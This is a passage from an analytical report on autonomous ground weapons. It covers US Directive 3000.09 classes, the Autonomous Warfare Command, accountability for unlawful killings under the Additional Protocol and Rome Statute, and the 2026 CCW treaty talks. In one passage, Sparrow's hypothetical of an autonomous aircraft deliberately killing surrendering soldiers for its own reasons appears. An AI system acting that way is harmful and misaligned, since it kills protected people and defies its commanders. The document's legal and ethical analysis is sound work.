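Congress could set its own rule. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force. A law would be harder to change than a directive, and it could also require more, depending on whether "authority" means authority over each shot or only over the order that starts the mission.

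### Who will apply the rules

Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7 and have the command begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and win "the cost exchange". The mission statement in Vincent's report doesn't mention human judgment.

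The president can create the command himself, but the special budget and buying powers Hegseth described may require legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Support in Congress looked "tenuous" in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

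The Army's own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command will have more direct influence on ground vehicles. The order that created it also set up a single acquisition office for autonomy and called for autonomous units in armor, fires and engineering. Any weapons that choose their own targets would have to pass both senior reviews by September 2028 to meet the Army's fielding goal of fiscal year 2028, unless an exemption or waiver applied.

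Under the 2023 directive, the two commands could develop, buy or use such a weapon, but the senior officials would still decide whether to approve it. The reviewers will be under pressure to hurry. A September memo from Hegseth on counter-drone weapons gives lawyers 10 days to review a weapon after they receive the necessary information, and stops the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is reasonable for a gun that shoots at drones, which are hard to mistake for civilians, but 10 days would be very little for reviewing a vehicle that shoots at people.

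The department also seems short of people to make its rules work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and that three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its 10 positions. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons, so this isn't evidence that anyone has broken Directive 3000.09. But the directive depends on the same principles and requires the kind of monitoring that three officials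 couldn't confirm.

### Britain and France

British policy has a similar result by different means. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean a person supervising in real time or setting the limits within which the weapon operates. The second option allows a weapon to fire without anyone's approval, a possibility the ministry's doctrine note described for a drone in 2011. Britain has also declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon system, so it has no equivalent of the American test for deciding which weapons need senior approval.

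The French defense ministry's ethics committee, an advisory body, took a firmer position in 2021. It recommended that France renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but accept, under conditions, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. The position could be firm partly because the committee had a narrow category of fully autonomous weapons in mind, those that could change their own operating rules and go beyond the framework their commanders had set. A vehicle that keeps learning in the field, as Kott and Stump hoped, might qualify. A tree-line platoon with fixed software and a fixed boundary probably would not, even if it picked its own targets.

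### The tree-line platoon under American review

An army could build the tree-line platoon in several ways, and the 2023 directive treats them differently.

| Version of the platoon | Class | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Operator picks every target, and the vehicles have no other firing mode | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| The same vehicles, with a second mode in which they pick targets themselves | Autonomous in that mode | Needed |
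| Vehicles pick and shoot soldiers while an operator can stop them | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Needed, because the targets are people |
| Vehicles shoot down rockets and drones aimed at them while an operator can stop them | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not needed |
| The same defensive weapon, built to keep firing when jammed | Autonomous, probably not operator-supervised | Probably needed |
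| Vehicles clear the trees on a mission order, with no link | Autonomous | Needed |
| Vehicles attack any enemy tank on one road for 20 minutes, with no link | Autonomous | Needed, because this is an attack and nobody supervises it |

The second row could affect many vehicles if Coffman was right that firing without a human in the loop is technically feasible. If the Army buys a vehicle with this as an intended mode, the vehicle needs senior approval even if soldiers promise never to use the mode. If engineers could add the mode later with a software update, the vehicle can enter service without approval, but the update would need its own review.

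It is less clear whether the exemption covers a defensive weapon that keeps firing when jammed. Operators must be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage, even when it fails, and the Department of Defense lists jamming as a cause of failure. This suggests that a gun nobody can stop during jamming isn't operator-supervised and so loses the exemption. A gun that switches itself off when it loses its link to the operator would keep the exemption but leave the vehicle defenseless against rockets. An official who wanted the exemption could argue that shooting at rockets does no unacceptable damage, so nobody needs to be able to stop the gun.

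The review is least demanding for the version in which an operator picks every target, which makes sense if the operator is really choosing. If the operator is only clearing a backlog of requests, the software is in effect selecting the targets, yet the platoon is still exempt. Testing might reveal this problem, since the department requires designs that let people exercise judgment. But testers would have to run all eight vehicles at once, with civilians in the scene, and count the wrong targets the operator approved.

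Getting approval for the platoon with no link would be hard. It could meet the rule on time and area if it had a good map and a clock. But its designers would also have to show, under realistic conditions, how it accounts for risks to people it shouldn't shoot. No public test has shown that software can recognize a farmer or a wounded soldier among trees. The tank-hunting version has an easier task.

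A weapon's class also limits how commanders may use it in combat. Under the directive, the senior US commanders who run operations need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover. If the Army had bought the eight vehicles as semi-autonomous, the vehicles would have had to stop choosing new targets when the link failed halfway across the field. A commander who wanted them to keep firing at new targets would have needed approval from Washington before they set out.

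## Who answers for an unlawful attack by an autonomous ground unit?

Suppose the commander gets that approval, and the eight vehicles keep choosing targets after jamming cuts their link. An enemy soldier in the tree line puts down his rifle and raises his hands. The software labels him an armed enemy, and a vehicle kills him. Anyone nearby would have seen that he was surrendering, but the operator is at the command post and can't see him because the link is down.

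Article 41 of Additional Protocol I bans attacks on people who are out of the fight if the attacker recognizes their condition or, "in the circumstances", should. A soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender is protected, provided he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Case Matrix Network, an online legal resource on international crimes, quotes the commentator Michael Cottier, who explains that the rule protects people between surrender and capture. Armed autonomous vehicles would lengthen that interval, because the soldier might have to stand in the open until people arrived to capture him. Software could mistake a few steps toward shelter for an escape.

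Under the Protocol, shooting a man who has surrendered is a war crime only if someone does it willfully and "in the knowledge" that he is out of the fight. An army can therefore carry out an unlawful attack without any individual being guilty of a war crime, and autonomous weapons make that more likely.

### Command responsibility needs a guilty subordinate

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Article 86 of the Protocol applies when a subordinate has committed a breach and the superior knew of it in time, or had information that should have led to that conclusion, but did not take all feasible measures. Under Article 87, a commander's duties include making sure that subordinates know the law, stopping and reporting violations and, where appropriate, starting disciplinary or criminal proceedings. According to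 a text in the ICRC's online casebook, "commander" covers everyone from senior strategists to non-commissioned soldiers with a few subordinates.

The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is stricter. Under Article 28, it is enough that a military commander "should have known". According to a document on the court's website, the diplomats who negotiated the Protocol had specifically dropped that phrase. The difference could matter if the software had a flaw. If a test report describing the flaw lay unread in the commander's files, the commander had the information and Article 86 of the Protocol might apply. If any careful officer would have asked for a test but nobody ran one, only the Rome Statute's wording clearly covers the failure.

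The United States has ratified neither treaty. But the ICRC regards command responsibility as customary law in both international and civil wars, so it binds even states that have not ratified the treaties. The court can also try an American for a crime committed in a country that has joined it. It gives particular attention to crimes that are part of a plan or committed on a large scale, so a single shooting would more likely go to a court-martial.

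These rules are hard to apply to machines. Article 87 covers "members of the armed forces" and "other persons", and a vehicle is neither. The word "forces" in the Rome Statute might include machines, but those forces must be committing crimes, which normally require intent and knowledge. Software that mislabels a person has no intent or knowledge, so it commits no crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. Afterward, the commander can have engineers repair the vehicle but can't punish it or refer it to a prosecutor.

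*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper mainly about cyber operations, adds that a machine may act so fast that nothing warns the commander before the harm occurs. It concludes that command responsibility makes the accountability problem worse instead of solving it. That conclusion is too pessimistic about ground forces, because people still send the vehicles and can commit crimes by doing so. If a platoon commander knowingly uses vehicles that shoot surrendering soldiers, that officer is the guilty subordinate, and a battalion commander who knew and did nothing could be held responsible under Article 28 of the Rome Statute.

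### What the commander intended and knew

A court can also treat the platoon as a weapon and judge the person who used it. A commander who sends the vehicles to kill prisoners is as guilty as one who shoots the prisoners with a rifle. An order to leave nobody in the trees alive could be a crime even if every vehicle broke down before reaching them, because declaring that no quarter will be given is a separate crime under the Rome Statute.

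The harder case is a commander who does not want an unlawful attack but knows that the software makes mistakes. For most crimes, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires the accused to mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", not merely that it may. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof uses a somewhat wider standard in *War torts* (2016), where she says that war crimes must be "willful", which can mean intent or recklessness depending on the violation. A reckless commander knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen.

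Suppose the software misreads one surrender in ten, and a platoon commander expects one enemy soldier to surrender. The chance of an unlawful killing is 10 percent. Accepting that risk may be reckless, but the commander can't know that the killing will happen. If a general sends such platoons into 20 fights with one surrender in each, the chance of at least one unlawful killing is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). The general is much closer than the platoon commander to knowing that someone will be killed unlawfully, but doesn't know in which fight. The text of Article 30 of the Rome Statute does not settle whether such statistical knowledge is enough.

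An honest mistake is a defense if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. A commander who sincerely believed the software recognized raised hands could escape conviction, even if the belief was careless. This gives commanders a reason not to read test reports. A "should have known" standard removes that incentive, but Article 28 applies it only to commanders whose forces commit crimes.

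Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causing an attack from being legally responsible for it. A commander's order or a programmer's code may have helped cause a death, but a prosecutor must still connect that person to it through intent, knowledge or recklessness. This is especially difficult when the machine behaved unpredictably because it had learned something new, misread its sensors or malfunctioned.

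### The argument that nobody can fairly be blamed

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) from the principle that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He considers this the least respect we owe an enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The more autonomous a machine is, he argues, the less fair it seems to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, since neither chose what it did. The machine can't usefully be held responsible either, because punishing it would mean nothing. He concludes that if nobody can answer for the deaths, it is unethical to use the weapon.

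Sparrow's example is an aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that it does so deliberately, knowing that they want to surrender, for reasons of its own such as the burden of guarding prisoners. The tree-line vehicle is different because it mislabels a man. Sparrow says that ordinary fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, and a vehicle with fixed software is closer to such a weapon than to his aircraft. A vehicle that kept learning in the field would be harder to classify.

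His comparison with antipersonnel mines is more troubling in the tree line case. He objects to mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. Similarly, nobody decided that the man with raised hands should die. The commander decided only to send vehicles that would select their own targets.

Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve every shot would avoid the problem for a while. The manager of the Army's Future Combat Systems program insisted to him that people would give that approval. Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement eventually, because the military pressures that favor using robots also favor letting the robots choose targets.

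Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) makes the legal version of the argument, finding serious obstacles to holding individuals accountable under both criminal and civil law. Its co-publisher, Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, warned that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability, leaving nothing to deter future crimes and no retribution for victims. For vehicles like the ones in the tree line, this objection is stronger than Sparrow's because it doesn't depend on the machine having reasons.

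*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and claims to prove mathematically that accountability in groups of people and AI agents is impossible under certain formal conditions. It is about AI in general, not weapons. Courts don't have to accept those conditions. For example, they can hold one person liable for a whole harm even if several people contributed to it.

### Replies that keep a person responsible

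One answer to Sparrow is that the officer who switches the weapon on remains responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that an AI system is not an agent, so its actions don't break the link between the officer and the result. The officer could choose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

The foreseeability of mistakes is a good reason to reject the idea that the machine's autonomy excuses everyone. But all weapons make some mistakes, so foreseeability doesn't separate a commander who demanded thorough tests from one who skipped them. It is also not enough for a criminal conviction, because foreseeing a possible error is not the same as knowing that the unit will kill a man with raised hands.

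Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a military conflict. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a sufficiently senior person accepts responsibility in advance. A general or minister who had to sign such a promise would want to see good test results first, and a victim's family would know whom to ask for an explanation. But it would be unjust to imprison someone for a death they could not have prevented, even if they had volunteered. The promise makes more sense if the penalty is dismissal or resignation.

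Armies can also impose penalties short of criminal punishment. Dickinson (2018) argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the debate has overlooked administrative accountability. An army can investigate a killing, relieve a commander, withdraw a vehicle or change its training without proving that anyone meant to kill. Article 86 mentions disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility, and national military law can punish an officer for neglecting a duty. These measures fill part of the gap that criminal law leaves, but the army runs the investigation itself and may prefer not to know what happened.

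As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, governments have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that weapons must operate within a responsible human chain of command. These principles don't establish which person in the chain should answer for an unlawful attack, or what that person must have known to be held responsible.

### State responsibility and war torts

States can be liable even when no individual is guilty. According to the ICRC's casebook, international law traditionally treats violations as acts of states. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict that violates the rules must pay compensation "if the case demands" and is responsible for everything the persons in its armed forces do. That wording doesn't cover a vehicle, which is not a person, but *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points to the international rule that a state answers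 for the conduct of its organs. An army is an organ of the state, so the state is responsible whether a soldier or a machine fired.

In principle, this largely closes the gap, but a family may still get nothing. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) points out that international law gives individual civilians no remedy of their own for harm in war. The Protocol's fact-finding commission can investigate only if a state has accepted its authority or consents to the inquiry, and it publishes its findings only if all the parties ask. The vehicle's recordings might show the raised hands more reliably than any witness could, but they belong to the army that sent the vehicle. Compensation also doesn't satisfy Sparrow's demand for a person who can explain the decision.

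Crootof (2016) proposed borrowing from tort law, the part of domestic law that makes people pay for harm they cause, often when no crime was committed. She argued that autonomous weapons may sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She thought no one should be convicted in such a case, but she wanted liability for the unintended wrong. In an earlier draft, she suggested that autonomous weapons might lead states to recognize international "war torts", much as the Industrial Revolution fostered modern tort law.

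In 2022 Crootof extended her proposal to lawful accidents. Suppose an autonomous vehicle fires at an armed soldier and the bullet kills a farmer who nobody could have known was there. If the attack was lawful, the state owes the farmer's family nothing under existing international law. Under Crootof's proposal, the family could receive compensation without showing that anyone did wrong.

War torts would suit software errors well because a victim's family wouldn't have to prove what a programmer or commander was thinking. Large enough payments would also give an army a financial reason to fix its software, though a rich country might treat small ones as one more cost of fighting. States would have to agree to the system, and those with the largest numbers of autonomous weapons would have the most to pay.

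### Three versions of the tree-line killing

Responsibility for the death of the man who raised his hands depends on what the commander knew about the software before giving the order. In all three versions below, the vehicles kill him while the link is down, so neither the commander nor the operator could have stopped the shot.

| The commander... | Commander | Operator | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
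| Knew that the software misread surrender | War crime if a killing was practically certain; possibly if the commander was reckless | Possible crime if the operator knew and helped on purpose | Crime only if it supplied the vehicles in order to help commit one; possible civil claim | Responsible for the violation; may owe compensation |
| Should have known | Probably no war crime; discipline or a charge of neglect | Discipline for hiding a known fault | Possible civil claim if it hid or carelessly missed the fault | Same |
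| Could not have known | No guilt for this death; must report it and act on it | No guilt | Depends on what it knew | Probably the same, though a state could dispute it |

Even a commander who knew about the fault may not have known that anyone would surrender. That defense would be weak if enemy soldiers had been surrendering all week. But if nobody had surrendered for a month, a prosecutor might have to rely on recklessness, and the outcome could depend on which court heard the case.

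An operator who knew about the fault and launched the vehicles anyway could not simply blame the commander. Under the Rome Statute, obeying an order is no defense for someone who knew the order was unlawful. But a person who assists a crime is usually liable only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an operator who hoped that nobody would surrender had no such purpose.

The same requirement protects most developers. A company that knowingly sells a faulty vehicle usually does so for profit and doesn't intend the vehicle to kill prisoners. The International Criminal Court also tries only individuals, so it couldn't prosecute the company itself. Families could try to sue the company, but US law gives military contractors considerable protection from such claims.

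The accountability gap is widest when the commander should have known of the danger but didn't, for example because they never opened an available test report. If a human sergeant had shot the man, and the commander had ignored reports about that sergeant, command responsibility could apply. With a vehicle there is no guilty subordinate, and a charge of personally committing the crime would probably fail too, because the commander was only careless. The legal case would therefore be weaker, even though the death was the same and the carelessness much the same.

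Convicting a commander who could not have known the vehicle would fail would be unfair. Perhaps the software passed every test and failed only in an unusual mixture of smoke and low sun. The state might also deny any violation. Article 41 protects a person who "should be recognized" as surrendering, and the state could argue that the vehicle's cameras could not have recognized him. It is unclear from the text whether the standard is what those cameras could recognize or what a soldier in the same place could. The soldier standard makes more sense, because otherwise an army could reduce its legal duties by buying worse cameras.

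Commanders can also claim ignorance of each fault only once, provided the army investigates. After the first killing, the commander has to report what happened. A commander who receives the findings and sends the vehicles out again unchanged knew about the fault, or should have known even without reading them. If the army doesn't investigate, every commander can keep claiming ignorance.

### Is a robot unit like a trusted junior officer?

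Rowland and Hester want soldiers to use mission command with autonomous formations, and Hepworth and colleagues treat the machine as a subordinate. If machines were comparable to human subordinates, a commander could send out a robot platoon much as a colonel sends a trusted lieutenant, and would answer for its conduct only after failing to respond to a warning.

Comparing the command of autonomous vehicles to the command of troops is useful before the fighting starts. A colonel has to choose a capable lieutenant, explain the purpose and limits of the task, and step in on learning that something has gone wrong, but isn't expected to watch every shot the lieutenant's platoon fires. A commander of autonomous vehicles has similar duties, such as studying test results, setting a boundary and recalling vehicles that behave badly.

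The comparison between an autonomous vehicle and a subordinate officer fails once someone has died unlawfully. If a lieutenant shoots a prisoner, a court can try the lieutenant. It is fair to judge the lieutenant's colonel mainly on what the colonel knew and did about it, because somebody else committed the crime. A vehicle cannot take any of the blame, so if its commander is judged by the same standard as the colonel, nobody carries the main guilt. The law should therefore expect the commander to know how the vehicles behave before using them, as it would with any other weapon.

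A lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order. Anyone ordered to leave nobody alive must refuse, and could go to prison for obeying. This duty protects against bad commanders as well as careless ones. An autonomous vehicle would reject such an order only if its programmers had anticipated it.

Trust in a person also carries over to new situations better than trust in software. An officer who has treated prisoners decently in one village will probably do so in the next, whereas software that recognizes raised hands on a sunny range may miss them in smoke. Because all eight vehicles run the same software, they may all make the same mistake at the same time, which eight lieutenants would be unlikely to do. But engineers who find the fault can correct it in every vehicle at once.

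The comparison also fails at the lowest level of command. The ICRC's casebook counts even a junior leader with a few subordinates as a commander. A sergeant in charge of eight vehicles and no people has no subordinates, so command responsibility would no longer apply to a sergeant whose soldiers had been replaced with machines, even though the law had not changed.

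## What limits do states and campaigners want in international law?

A treaty could settle some of these cases in advance by forbidding armies to use vehicles that choose which people to shoot. Governments have discussed new rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

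### From the first meetings to a draft text

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that three years of informal meetings led the convention's members to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. The GGE session that ended on August 31, 2018, five days before Kott's talk, produced a list of ten possible guiding principles. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty, but the group didn't agree to do so. In 2019 the group added an eleventh principle, on how people and machines interact, and the members endorsed the list.

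Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people stay responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. But the principles ban nothing and don't define an autonomous weapon. A laboratory could have pursued every part of Kott's concept without breaching them.

At their Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, members promised only to "intensify" their efforts, which the ICRC called a missed opportunity. In November 2023, as the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) recalls, they extended the GGE's work and asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. They deliberately left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty, a political declaration or something in between.

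The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then wrote a draft that diplomats called the "rolling text" because he kept revising it. The earliest version in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates from November 26, 2024. As the draft developed, more governments wanted to turn it into an agreement. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported that 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 CCW members, just over half of the CCW's membership.

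### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report on the evening of September 4, 2026, the last day of its mandate. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from the day before. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Consensus means no government objected, so it is weaker evidence of support than 128 votes in favor.

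In den Bosch presented the report on September 8 at a meeting to prepare for the next Review Conference. He said the group had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, the application of IHL, the need for "control and human judgment", and measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The UN published an automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which isn't an official record but contains most governments' reasons.

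Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes to the table at the last minute. According to the delegations that regretted the losses, the group had given up:

- an explicit ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit
- requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and that investigators be able to trace what they did
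- legal reviews of weapons after modification
- a requirement that a person authorize significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets
- a role for ethical considerations

The December 18 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains no requirement of predictability or traceability, and Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants in later consultations asked for it to be restored. The chair had restored it by the summer, but governments then removed it again.

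The deletions matter for ground vehicles. If a vehicle killed a man with raised hands, a tracing requirement would help investigators establish how its software had labeled him. A rule on changes to the mission would prevent a vehicle from widening its own search area if it found nobody in the trees. Norway's delegate said the limits of acceptable autonomy had yet to be determined.

The requirement for control that states agree on is also loosely defined. Italy's delegate spoke of people exercising control and judgment "directly or indirectly". A commander who set a boundary and a time limit, then lost contact with the platoon, could claim to have exercised indirect control. Türkiye put on record that it doesn't read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

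### Two more years to "elaborate" an instrument

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 to the early hours of November 21, 2026. Its members gave the GGE a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters there was at least "a mandate for high contracting parties to elaborate within two years", according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

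The verb "elaborate" was a compromise. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. In UN practice, "elaborate" can also describe work on a treaty. In 2019, for example, the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, which became a binding treaty. But the Assembly had specified a convention, while the CCW's members specified only an "instrument". That word leaves open whether the result would be binding, an ambiguity that matters more than the choice of verb.

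In 2028 the GGE is due to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol to the CCW. Any state that opposes binding rules can still block them at that point. The instrument is supposed to cover how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states implement it, alongside "other possible measures". That wording suits governments that want only to explain existing law, although the last phrase leaves room for more.

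Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The coalition also objected that states had excluded civil society and observers from many of the discussions, Anews reports. Both judgments of the mandate are reasonable. The GGE can now draft an instrument instead of a list of elements, but no state has agreed to be bound by it.

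### The call by 163 states

In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC says that 163 of the UN's 193 member states used it to call for negotiating an instrument.

The previous year's resolution made a weaker, less direct request. In it, the UN General Assembly called on CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". According to Stop Killer Robots, 156 states supported it, slightly fewer than supported the later resolution.

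Neither resolution obliges a government to do anything. States can also vote to negotiate an instrument while disagreeing about whether it should be binding. Halfway through the November conference, the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* was well below 163. These counts come from organizations that want a treaty, though the votes are public.

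The campaign has suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, if the CCW cannot agree. This would let negotiations start, but it would not bring in the states whose armies build most of the weapons, because the Assembly cannot make a state join a treaty.

### Why governments disagree about a treaty

Russia argues that IHL already fully covers these weapons and sees no convincing case for further restrictions or bans. It also claims autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that people must control the weapons, but it wants each state to decide how. Russia is right that existing law protects someone who is surrendering, but that law doesn't specify how long an armed vehicle may keep choosing targets after it loses its communications link. If each state decides separately, one army's vehicles may stop after a minute while another's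 continue all day. Austria wants common rules partly to avoid "a myriad of national approaches".

The United States also opposed a binding agreement in November, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS, relayed by Yeni Şafak. In September its delegate had praised the agreed description and asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings, and specialist subgroups, because states still had to work out how existing rules apply and when they should review a modified weapon. The United States also proposed that governments voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law, partly to build confidence. These positions are consistent with its domestic policy, which regulates the weapons without banning any type.

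India would let the GGE continue deliberating and wants future rules to leave room for legitimate research and peaceful uses. It warned against stigmatizing new technology or setting up rival talks elsewhere, and said that states face different security conditions. Israel stressed that the elements do not prejudge the nature of any agreement, and offered to continue the discussion. China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but gave no view on a binding treaty in its short statement.

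Brazil leads much of the opposing camp. In September it spoke for 47 states that wanted to use the GGE's report as a basis for negotiations, and Algeria made a similar call on behalf of the African members. In its own statement, Brazil asked for a binding protocol and said that merely renewing the GGE's old mandate would be unacceptable. Supporters argue that, after more than a decade of talks, only negotiation will settle the open questions. Norway proposed combining binding rules with practical guidelines and using specialist meetings where necessary, as CCW members did when negotiating on unexploded munitions in the early 2000s.

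Both camps cite the speed of technical change. India wants rules that can keep pace with it, while treaty supporters fear that armies will buy the weapons before rules exist. A rule about choosing and attacking targets should stay useful longer than one about a particular kind of software. In den Bosch said that the GGE wrote its description to last as technology changes.

Singapore said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed out. The 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines provides evidence for and against this view. Most countries joined even though the United States, Russia, China and India did not, and the ban helped make the weapon disreputable. But in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave it. A government that expects to face autonomous vehicles may likewise decide to leave a treaty limiting them, especially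 if it believes such vehicles win battles.

### The two-tier proposal

Most governments that want new rules support a two-tier treaty that would ban certain autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society* (Maurer, 2021), by the then president of the ICRC, gives the basic version, which would ban weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target humans and strictly regulate the design and use of all others. Stop Killer Robots would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

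The GGE's two tiers are much weaker. The first tier of the December 2025 draft prohibits only conduct that IHL already forbids, such as attacks on civilians and the use of indiscriminate weapons. The second tier contains measures that states "should" take, such as limiting where and how long a weapon operates. A government could accept both tiers and still believe it had taken on no new duties. Russia and the ICRC can therefore both agree to "prohibitions and regulations" while disagreeing about whether the law should change.

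The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to add two rules. The first would ban weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words closely follow the definition of a mine in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces would adopt them and that criminals or armed groups would acquire them.

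The second rule would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because other objects, like a barn that soldiers are firing from, may stop being lawful targets before the weapon strikes.

Opponents can argue that the first rule would ban a weapon even where it caused no unlawful harm, for instance on an isolated island where every person was an enemy soldier still fighting. The ICRC's reasoning allows for such rare cases, but a commander who thinks an area contains only fighters may be mistaken, as in the tree line. A rule that depended on the commander's belief would fail whenever that belief was wrong. However, an army that obeyed the simpler rule would lose the use of its vehicles against infantry whenever nobody could approve the shots.

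### Do these rules reach ground maneuver?

None of the main proposals restricts autonomous movement by itself. They apply to systems that identify, select and engage targets without a person, so a vehicle may find its own route, hide, and take up a firing position as long as a person chooses what it shoots. Türkiye has said it reads the GGE's text as allowing weapons to act autonomously within limits that a person has authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation". It did not explain whether self-protection includes killing a soldier who fires a rocket at the vehicle.

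The proposals therefore do not cover the ways movement shapes the decision to fire. Suppose eight vehicles approach along a ditch and their cameras never show the farmer's tractor. If an operator approves each shot from a cropped picture, the proposed rules do not apply to the platoon. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. It would not have applied when a person approves every shot, although automation bias is at least as serious a problem in that case.

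On September 4, In den Bosch read out his understanding of the agreed description of an autonomous weapon, according to the UN transcript. He said a system is judged by what it "is capable of". The GGE had rejected proposals to judge a weapon by its main function or the purpose it was designed for. On this reading, a vehicle with a built-in mode for choosing its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if it was sold for reconnaissance.

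The table applies three sets of rules to versions of the tree-line platoon. The middle column treats the December measures as if states followed them, although they are only recommendations.

| Version of the platoon | September 2026 elements | December 2025 draft | With the ICRC's two additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives itself; operator picks every target; no other firing mode | Outside the rules | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |
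| The same, with an unused mode for attacking soldiers by itself | Probably inside, because of its capability | Probably inside | Probably unlawful, because of its design |
| Chooses soldiers to shoot while an operator can stop it | Lawful only if the attack complies with IHL | Doubtful, because the draft mentions only "military objects" | Unlawful |
| Clears the trees with no link | Same test, much harder to pass | Doubtful for the same reason; would also need a way to shut itself off | Unlawful |
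| Attacks any enemy tank on one road for 20 minutes, with no link | Lawful only if the attack complies with IHL | Acceptable if it can shut itself off | Acceptable on the same condition |

The GGE's description also evidently excludes weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, an exception that could matter a great deal on land. The explanation given by In den Bosch resembles the American test. A particular formation that planners have identified qualifies for the exception, but a general category of target does not.

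"Armed soldiers in the trees" is a category, so the rules still cover the original platoon. But suppose a drone had seen an enemy squad enter the trees and the commander had ordered the vehicles to attack it. The commander could claim to have chosen a specific group. The vehicles would still have to identify the squad's members, and they might mistake the farmer for one. Even perfect identification would not protect the wounded soldier, because he does belong to the squad. If states added the ICRC's ban to this description, the ban would have the same gap, because it applies only to weapons that fit the description. Ordinary IHL would still protect both men.

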